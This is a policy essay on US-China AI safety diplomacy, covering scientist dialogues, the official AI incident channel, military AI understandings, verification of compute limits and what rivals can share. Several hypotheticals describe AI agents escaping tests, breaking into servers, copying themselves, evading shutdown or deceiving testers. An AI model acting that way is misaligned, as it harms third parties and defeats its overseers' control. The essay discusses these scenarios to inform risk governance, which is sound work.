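The organisers list 47 people who signed at least one of the first three statements. Many of the Chinese signatories hold posts that would get them heard in China. They include the former diplomat Fu Ying, the State Council adviser Xue Lan, and two leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, its chair Huang Tiejun and its director Wang Zhongyuan. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. The Western signatories are mostly professors. Only one of them, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, works for a leading American developer, and he signed only in Venice. The Chinese group therefore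 included more people who could change what a company does.

Nobody on the list works for CAICT, which drafts the Chinese companies' promises. Company attendance has also depended on location. Four people from Chinese business signed in Beijing, but only one, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, signed in Venice six months later. Executives may find it easier to travel within Beijing than to fly to Italy, so an organiser who wants companies to attend should probably hold meetings near them.

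### What became of the red lines

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their proposed bans, which they called red lines, to senior officials and chief executives. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic. Officials can easily express enthusiasm without acting on it, so what people did afterwards is a better test of the meeting's effect.

The most direct link between a statement and a company is at Zhipu. Zhang Peng signed the red lines in March 2024, and two months later his company signed the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own danger thresholds, which are roughly its own red lines. Zhang may have been ready to sign in Seoul because he had already thought the issue through in Beijing, or he may have signed both because he held those views anyway. Either way, the effect on the company's practice has been small, since Zhipu had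 still not published the promised safety framework by June 2026.

The effect on the other Chinese companies was even smaller. Nine months after the Beijing meeting, CAICT and the AIIA wrote commitments with no thresholds for 17 of them.

A second possible result is TC260's safety framework of September 2024, in which Chinese officials first included the possibility that an AI system might acquire resources and copy itself. The wording resembles the red lines that the scientists had published six months earlier. But resemblance, which Pugwash also relied on when it claimed credit for a Soviet proposal in 1964, does not establish influence, and TC260's drafters could have found the same idea in many newspapers. Chinese experts who commented on the framework quoted Hinton, who had signed the Beijing statement but was also giving many press interviews.

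The dialogues' influence on people is easier to document. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, the four main figures in CnAISDA, all signed the statements in both Beijing and Venice. AI safety institutes were a topic at Venice, and five months later the four launched CnAISDA as China's counterpart to those institutes. Chinese scientists had been calling for one since June, so the four did not need Venice to give them the idea. But when CnAISDA appeared, foreign scientists already knew whom to write to. Hodgkin and Kaplan had spent years trying to rebuild that kind of connection with Zhou Peiyuan.

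### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security. It is about what governments might do with AI systems, whereas IDAIS is mainly about what the systems themselves might do. Hass and Edelman (2026), both former officials, describe the dialogue from the American side in *From Geneva*, a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. Edelman says that it rests on mutual interest and that the governments do not trust each other. Hass adds that some meetings seem to achieve nothing but are followed by sudden progress.

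Their case for private talks is mostly that officials lack time. Edelman says officials rarely have a hundred hours to spend on one problem and rely on outsiders to work out where policies might overlap. Governments can adopt or reject ideas from such talks with what he calls "total deniability". The drawback is that this deniability will leave little evidence of any influence the talks have.

The most favorable claim about the dialogue is that it laid the groundwork for the November 2024 statement in Lima, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is plausible, because the dialogue covered that subject and its members had been discussing it with well-connected people on the other side for five years.

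There is little evidence that private talks helped produce the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Hass and Edelman spend part of the podcast answering people who are cynical about such talks, but they never mention the statement, which would have been their best example. They may have been discreet, or the podcast may have been too short. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) credits the statement to official talks in May 2024 instead. The American half hardly needed preparing, since the Pentagon had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. If the Tsinghua participants helped, it was by persuading Beijing that it could say the same without giving anything away. Nobody has published evidence that they did, and Chinese officials had another obvious reason to agree, because they gave up nothing by agreeing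 and nobody could check whether they complied.

Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier models. In April 2025 the government of Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers, including employees of leading American developers and professors from Chinese universities. They published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It contains no requests to governments, which is probably why so many people could sign it. Laboratories in Shanghai and London can choose projects from the same list.

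### Geneva, and two years without talks

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry diplomat, complained about American restrictions on technology, chiefly chips. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". In his account, the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and the goals, and no second session followed.

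Concordia AI judges the talks more favorably, because it treats the nuclear statement six months later as a product of them. The two views are compatible, since each side can still learn from a badly prepared meeting that the other might agree on one subject. In 2024, nuclear command was about the only subject on which agreement required neither side to change anything. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until September 2026, more than two years after Geneva.

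### Beijing in May, New York in September

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called the talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", a concern the scientists also took up in London. China did not specify in its announcement what the dialogue would cover. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. His remarks suggest that Beijing was open to a broader agenda.

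Chinese scholars published their own suggestions that week, and Concordia AI collected them. The suggestions show what people with access to officials thought they could propose, though none was government policy.

- Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She proposed four narrow projects: technical exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises in which both sides work through an imagined AI crisis, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She was also worried that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.
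- Sun Chenghao, from the same centre, wanted to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and by working out detailed rules for assessing the risks.
- Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms. She warned that China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US".

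A fourth contribution, from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large think tank in Beijing, cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, to argue that AI was advancing fast enough to make managing its risks a global problem. The citation lets us trace a scientific assessment from an international group to a Chinese institution that advises the leadership, which the surviving evidence does not let us do for most ideas at Pugwash. The institute's analysts found the report useful, though they may have used it to support a conclusion they had already reached.

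Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began in New York on 20 September, about ten weeks after the end of that period, as a side item in his trade negotiations with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject only in its last sentence. The commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

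The people responsible for AI risk in these talks are mainly the people responsible for tariffs. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and their leaders listen to them, which is an advantage, but the arrangement also exposes the talks to quarrels about trade. At the September summit Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, and the next decision on it does not appear to be due until their meeting in Miami in mid-December.

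### One agreement in two texts

Xi visited Washington that week, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences from both.

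| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

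Both texts are very short and the same in substance, and their differences in tense and preposition matter little. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so both evidently counted the New York session as the first.

The two governments also use different names for AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording but continued to say "artificial intelligence" in the same answer, CCTV News reported. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to the change.

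Readers can usually treat SI as another way of writing AI. But people who study catastrophic risk already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. Read that way, the White House text would commit the two countries to discussing such systems and to warning each other only about accidents involving them. A Chinese official relying on the State Council's version would expect a warning even if an ordinary chatbot had helped someone break into a bank. The drafters clearly intended the broader sense, but the two versions now use different terms, which adds to the existing trouble with *anquan*. Xiao's proposal for talks on terminology seems more useful now than it did in May.

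### Who answers, and when to call

The incident channel is the most concrete result of any of these talks. Bessent made it his priority in New York, and some people in Washington have compared it to the Cold War hotline with Moscow. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

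Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent, told to collect freight prices, breaks into the computers of a port in Texas and begins copying itself to other machines. The port's engineers trace the intrusion to China. American officials would have to guess whether this was an attack by the Chinese military or a program behaving in a way nobody in China wanted, unless a communication channel let someone in Beijing tell them within the hour and ask for help stopping it. The Americans would still have to decide whether to believe the message, which would depend on what it contained and whether they could check any of it.

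Neither government has said who would make or answer that call, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about what would follow an alert. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify as "serious." The word is as vague as "small" was in Dean's talks with Kuznetsov, and it may fail in the same way.

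Chinese state media have been fairly open about what remains unsettled. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left the specifics for November. According to its account, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They then need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The account says that an oral understanding would not be enough.

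The domestic rules also matter, because a government can pass on only the incidents it has heard about. TC260's guide to AI incidents has no category for a system that escapes its operators' control. If officials in Beijing used that guide to decide what was serious, they might notify Washington about a wave of AI-generated rumours but learn about an escaped agent only from the press. Adding a category would be a small job for TC260, and a foreign scientist could usefully suggest it.

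Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for talking regularly before anything goes wrong. That seems right. Officials who have spoken every month about minor faults will know what a normal call sounds like, and will probably believe a report of a major fault sooner than strangers using the line for the first time in an emergency would.

The private talks' best claim to a result rests on four proposals that Xiao, the Chinese counterpart of Hass and Edelman in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published on 12 May. By September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel. By November Bessent expected them to exchange their best methods of testing models before release, and the Chinese side wanted to settle definitions. Only the crisis exercises had not appeared on the official agenda. This sequence is consistent with officials taking up proposals that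 the dialogue's members had worked out. But Cai also listed incident reporting and testing methods two days after Xiao did, so the ideas were already common among Chinese specialists, and officials on either side could have thought of an incident channel without help.

### The missing exchange and the Shenzhen understanding

As late as 24 November, the caption to Abiri's (2026) article *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么*, in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still listed the next round of the dialogue as planned for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. The officials may have met quietly, or the date may have slipped. They may also have counted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which Bessent had said beforehand would advance the dialogue. If so, there is no sign that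 the questions about definitions and staffing were raised there.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reported his remarks. China does not appear to have published a text of its own, so the understanding currently rests on an American official's recollection in a television interview.

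Read literally, the first of Bessent's two phrases applies to every military decision, including a drone's choice of which lorry to hit. The second applies only to major actions, and he returned to it a moment later when he said that no major military operation should start without a human. The drone strike that killed three civilians at Zaporizhzhia in July would break a rule based on the first phrase but probably not one based on the second. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the two countries used about nuclear weapons in 2024. For example, an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved but has very little control.

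The understanding goes further than the 2024 statement in one way, by covering conventional war, where armies actually use AI, as well as nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. As it stands, each government can learn from it what the other is willing to have said about itself in public, which is of some use in a crisis, but not how the other's weapons work.

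In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude from these remarks that Washington wants to manage accidents but has no interest in slowing down. Beijing's priorities are similar, with development first, which may be why the two sides can agree on a hotline and avoid the subject of thresholds.

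### China's own forums

Western governments invited China to their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where it signed the declaration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused to. China also has its own forum, the World AI Conference, which has met in Shanghai since 2018 and began mainly as a trade fair. At the July 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

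The appeal to poorer countries is genuine and useful to Beijing. Many governments have had little say in summits arranged by rich countries, and they want access to models and training more than debates about extinction. Cai made openness to the Global South one of her three conditions for cooperation with Washington, and Yuyuan Tantian's list for November ended with a call to let more countries be heard. A Chinese-led organisation would meet that demand and let China choose the agenda.

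Its membership makes it a weak forum for dealing with catastrophic risk. Edelman points out that intergovernmental bodies generally leave out companies and civil society, although private companies, with help from universities, invented most of modern AI. An organisation of states could pass resolutions on loss of control for years without hearing from an engineer who had watched a model try to evade a shutdown. If it took safety seriously, it could still do things the bilateral talks can't, such as helping countries without testing laboratories examine the open models their hospitals and banks have downloaded.

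The Shanghai conference is more useful as a meeting place than as a rival body for governing AI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted a meeting of the IDAIS scientists in the city in the four days before the 2025 conference opened, and the scientists also met officials and company executives there. CnAISDA presented its framework for companies on the opening day. IDAIS has mostly failed to attract the AIIA's member companies since its 2024 meeting in Beijing, but a foreign researcher could meet many of them in the conference's exhibition hall.

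### Russia's place

Russia is almost absent from these discussions. None of the 47 people on the organisers' list of IDAIS signatories works for a Russian institution. Russia did not attend the Bletchley Park summit, and no Russian company was among the signatories at Seoul. It conducts its AI diplomacy mainly with friendly countries, through the AI Alliance's network of national associations, and with China.

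Russia's absence from these discussions has three causes. Western institutions cut ties after the invasion of Ukraine, Russian models are too weak to make Russian developers essential to discussions of frontier AI, and the treason cases give Russian scientists good reason to stay home. The absence does the most harm to talks on escalation.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as the bilateral meeting, at what Trump called the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a "Declaration toward Peace" (Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026)). In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) does not include AI among the points they agreed on, which he lists as reform of the United Nations, more refined fuel, limits on international courts, and the principle, which Ronald Reagan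 and Mikhail Gorbachev had affirmed in 1985, that nobody should fight a nuclear war.

The omission is striking because the United States and China had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and Sun had suggested in May that Russia join them. Repeating that agreement would have been no harder to verify than the rest of the declaration, and it would have been the first commitment on AI and nuclear weapons to include Russia, which has the largest nuclear stockpile. It is unclear from public accounts whether nobody proposed it or Putin refused.

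Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin remarked that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. If the dialogue takes place, its first agenda should include who or what may order a launch. The people who could prepare a Russian answer are more likely to work for the general staff or the Academy of Sciences than for Sber.

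## What rivals can share without strengthening each other

Scott Bessent expected American and Chinese officials to exchange their best methods of testing AI models before release. Each government first has to decide which methods to share. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid also gives a rival's engineers a score to improve, and it may show them how well the other side's models already do. Sharing training methods could also harm the rival's own citizens. Training that makes a model refuse to explain how to make nerve gas can also make it refuse to discuss a banned book, and the foreign scientist who taught the technique can't control which refusals the government orders.

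### Locks for the other side's bombs

American officials faced a version of this problem in the early 1960s, when they had to decide whether to share permissive action links, which stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code, with the Soviet Union. The United States had a selfish reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders would probably fire at Americans or their allies. Sharing them also carried a risk, since a government that trusts its locks can give weapons to more units and keep them readier for use.

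The United States shared the basic design. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains why, drawing on *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of such transfers by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An engineer can pass on the idea of a coded switch in one conversation, but it is much harder to explain a lock built deep into a warhead's electronics without explaining the warhead.

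China later asked for the same help but did not get it. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked him about the locks, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That treaty had not existed when the United States helped the Soviet Union. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). By 1994 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues suspected that Russia had since helped China with the locks. If they were right, the refusal gained the United States very little.

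### The weapons laboratories

Hecker's exchange with China's weapons scientists grew out of visits that Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had been arranging since the late 1970s. The Chinese side took some surprising risks. In 1990 it let five Americans tour Lop Nur, knowing that three of them worked on intelligence about foreign weapons.

In October 1994 Hecker visited the Mianyang headquarters of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He found the scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, and learned more about the Chinese programme than any earlier American delegation had. But his hosts did not tell him that the academy had exploded a device at Lop Nur that same week, which he learned only later. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads.

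Hecker wanted to build trust by beginning with basic science, and to include the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material, and officials from six parts of the government supervised the contacts. The best-known result was a demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for protecting nuclear material. This was a sensible subject because guarding the material better in China makes it harder for a terrorist to build a bomb without making Chinese warheads more accurate or powerful.

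Washington may not have noticed that it had approved the subject that mattered least to the people it most wanted to understand. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material and related tasks. The rest did mainly what American weapons laboratories do, and they wanted to discuss physics. Chinese weapons scientists also had a partner in Russia. In May 1993 one of its weapons laboratories sent a team to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind that weapons designers use.

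The exchange ended over spying. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most modern American weapons. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

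A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah was more cautious. It found that Chinese spies had obtained classified information, which had probably sped up parts of China's weapons programme. It thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. The panel advised the government to weigh the value of the laboratory contacts instead of ending them, but Congress and the agencies ignored this advice.

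Hecker is defending his own laboratory and programme, so his account calls for some caution. But nobody has shown that the secrets left through the exchange. The informant came forward in 1995, when the formal programme was only starting, but visits between the laboratories went back to 1978, so the dates alone don't rule out a leak through those earlier visits.

In the early 2000s the Chinese side asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Bush administration officials would have agreed to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange. Civilian institutes did more. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. Hecker does not know how much of this reached the military side, because he had lost his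 contacts there. Rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security as well, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a Washington non-profit that now helps run private talks on the subject. The latest talks took place near Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026.

### What can leak

In AI, the same engineering often improves both safety and ability, whereas work on guarding a weapons storeroom is easy to separate from work on a warhead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, further trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to do harm and also much more useful to its owner.

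Bucknall and 21 co-authors describe four risks for a government that cooperates with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. It could help the rival in particular to catch up. It could expose non-AI secrets, such as weak points in a power grid the researchers are trying to protect. A hostile partner could also use its access to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. The paper considers these risks in four fields of research.

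| Field | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Unlikely, with some exceptions | Low if both sides already know the claims | Possible: details of chips and data-centre security | A hidden back door could let a cheat pass the check |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Unlikely | Minimal | Low, unless the text goes into security details | No direct access, but states may bend standards their way |
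| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, probably by a small amount | Possible, but partners could see it happening | Possible where it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; back doors |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Indirect at most | Possible, through methods that draw out full ability | Likely in areas such as hacking | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

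Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on the harder two. Evaluations rank low partly because testers have to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques that reveal this also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, so a tester who shared that discovery with a rival would have helped the rival improve its own models.

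The ranking is a judgement by people who favour cooperation, two of whom work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS dialogues. It also covers only the risks, because the paper leaves the benefits to later research. Protocols are safe largely because they write down what everyone involved already knows, which also limits what either side can learn from them. Verification's high ranking depends on limiting the work to research on methods, because an inspector who walks through a data centre sees its chips, guards and cameras.

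Scientists have been taking some of these risks in public for years. Bucknall and colleagues point out that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. We can learn little from the joint papers about the danger of sharing unpublished work, since any rival could read them.

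### The rival's own citizens

The four risks leave out the risk to people who live under the rival government. That risk may be the hardest for a scientist who works with China or Russia to manage, since it does not depend on any secret getting out.

Chinese safety tests show how hard it is to separate safety work from censorship. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that CAICT's safety benchmark had listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", as a violation of the law, beside gambling and pornography. A British chemist who helped CAICT write better questions about nerve agents would be improving a system that also checks for forbidden speech. The questions would not improve the censorship, but a more reliable method of getting the model to refuse them would.

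Labels for AI-generated images raise a similar problem, though several writers consider them an easy subject. Bucknall and colleagues count them as a form of verification, and Siddiqui and colleagues want an American-led industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, to bring in Chinese companies. A hidden label that records which program made a picture helps newspapers spot fakes, but if it also records who used the program, it helps police find the person who made a cartoon of the president. Engineers can agree on a format that has no field for the user's identity, and a foreign partner could reasonably make that a condition of cooperating.

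Research on models that deceive their testers or copy themselves to other computers seems a better choice to share, because it is less useful to censors. It still has some use to them, since a model that never deceives its operators is also more reliable for propaganda work, but that benefit is small compared with the danger the research addresses.

### Subjects that both sides could discuss

In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, list subjects that private American and Chinese experts could usefully discuss at little risk. The two risks they considered were that the experts would pass on knowledge of how to build more capable systems, or accidentally reveal how capable a country's systems already are.

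Their list has seven themes. Three concern how developers, governments and international bodies should manage AI. The others are keeping dangerous AI away from third countries, how a disaster might happen, technical safety methods, and tests of whether models are safe. The technical methods they chose do little to make a model more useful. One is studying how AI systems interact, a problem familiar from 2010, when trading programs sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Another is detecting when a system starts behaving abnormally.

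Most of the list follows the rule of sharing only published information. The rule is hard to follow because a safety measure can reveal what a model can do. If a Chinese engineer mentions at dinner that her company has started testing its models for help with making pathogens, the Americans at the table may conclude that the next model is good at biology, though the company might only have copied a foreign rival's procedure. A sudden increase in precautions gives the same kind of signal. Guest and Williams accept that discussions limited to published work will often be less productive. They leave out the risk that someone spies on the participants, which a company would have to consider before sending an engineer abroad.

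Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for subjects on which the United States and China already agree. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Researchers who could read both languages went through them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or method of governance each discussed. For every subject, two of them separately rated the agreement between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion. They did not formally measure how often the raters agreed.

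They found strong agreement that AI should be reliable, that users should have access to information about a system and its outputs, that AI should be used to improve safety, and that companies and scholars should be consulted. Almost any two governments would agree on these subjects. Agreement was only moderate on dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, and on testing, outside audits and model registration. It was weak on risk assessments and disclosure.

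Later events have both weakened and strengthened those results. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump has since cancelled. But China's later safety frameworks have moved closer to the concerns in that order, warning about weapons and loss of control. The method also measures what governments and companies wrote for readers at home. Two countries may describe a danger in the same words and still refuse to discuss it with each other, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that talks on areas of common ground would not necessarily do the most good.

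All three papers discuss protecting model weights from theft. This example shows that the level of detail shared often matters more than the subject. Officials could agree on a standard, such as requiring two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. Neither side would have to describe the locks on its own building, a disclosure Guest and Williams warn against. Many Chinese companies publish their weights, so the standard would matter mainly for models they don't release.

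### How one side could check the other

A promise about AI will be more credible if the other side can verify it. Suppose the two governments agreed that no company would train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without giving notice and running agreed tests. Biden's order used the same threshold for requiring American developers to report to the government. Verification might work as follows.

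1. Each government declares its large data centres, with the number and type of AI chips in each.
2. The other government looks for undeclared sites, using records of chip sales, electricity use, satellite pictures and spot checks of shipments.
3. Inspectors or sealed devices measure how much computing each site does, without recording what the computers are working on.
4. Auditors confirm that the model which the company submits for testing is the one that the declared training produced.
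5. Both sides run the agreed tests in a closed system, so that the company does not see the questions in advance and the testers cannot copy the model.
6. The governments follow a procedure, agreed beforehand, for any result that does not match the declaration.

Some arithmetic shows what the first three steps could achieve. An AI chip of the 2023 generation performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A site running 100,000 of them at 40 percent of capacity performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reaches the limit in 29 days. Inspectors who came four times a year could miss the whole run, so the site would need continuous measurement. A company that hid 5,000 of the same chips in a warehouse would need about 19 months to reach the limit. The search for undeclared sites could therefore miss small ones without ruining the agreement, although faster chips shorten both times.

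Most of the technology for the later steps is missing. Bucknall and colleagues say that devices to measure computing inside the chips are at an early stage, and such devices would have to withstand tampering by their owners. Researchers have proposed ways to prove that a company trained a model on the data it names, and have built early versions of closed testing systems. They can prove mathematically that some software meets its specification, but cannot yet do this for large language models.

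Each side would also worry that the other had designed the checking equipment to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. To address the fear of spying, they point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation planes over one another. The planes carried only approved sensors that recorded limited detail, and the country below could inspect the plane first or supply its own. These safeguards worked technically for years, but the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

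A more basic gap is that verification can only confirm or refute a claim. Inspectors might confirm that a training run used the 8 × 10²⁵ operations the company had declared without learning whether the resulting model would lie to its testers. The amount of computing is also an imperfect guide to danger, since better methods let later developers get the same ability with less computing. The seismologists in Kazakhstan had an easier task because they could detect an explosion regardless of what its owner had declared.

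For now the two governments do not appear to be considering anything of this kind. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, proposed in *Foreign Policy* on 31 August 2026 that the official dialogue include regular technical meetings on testing methods, incident reports and the release of models. She did not propose inspections.

### One warning, worked through

Suppose an American company is testing whether an unreleased agent can break into a mock company network, and someone has left the test computers connected to the internet. While looking for a password, the agent breaks into the servers of a medical supplier in Chengdu and copies itself there. An engineer at the American company notices three hours later. The supplier's staff will soon see that an American program has broken into their systems, and they will have no way of knowing that it was an accident.

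A useful warning would have to contain most of the following.

| In the message | Why the other side needs it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent escaped and whether it is still running | To judge how urgent the problem is | How long the company took to notice |
| The addresses and accounts it used, and the traces it leaves | To find it and block it | How closely the company monitors its agents |
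| The software flaw it used | To close the flaw | How well the agent can hack, and a way into other systems with the same flaw |
| Whether it depends on the company's computers or runs on its own | To know whether cutting the connection is enough | Whether the model's weights have left the company |
| The instructions it had received | To judge whether this was an attack | That an unreleased model exists, and what the company is testing it for |

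The company can leave out the training method, the results of other tests and the prompts that bring out the agent's best performance, because the medical supplier does not need them. The supplier already has some of the information the message would reveal, since its own servers recorded what the agent did. A competent investigator in Chengdu might work out the flaw within days, and would then be much angrier than if the Americans had called.

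Those server records also let the Chinese side check the warning. If the American company sends a list of the agent's commands with exact times, the supplier can compare it with them. A match would show that this agent caused the intrusion, but it would not rule out an order from Washington, because a company could forge the agent's instructions. Practical help would probably be more convincing, since an attacker would be unlikely to tell the victim how to shut the program down.

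The flaw is the hardest item to share. The same software may run in American hospitals, and the Chinese agency that receives the warning may pass it to professional hackers who target hospitals. The company could tell the software's maker first and send the supplier only a filter that blocks the attack, although a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the filter. Reports of flaws have also led to trouble recently. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database accused Anthropic's Claude of containing a back door, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

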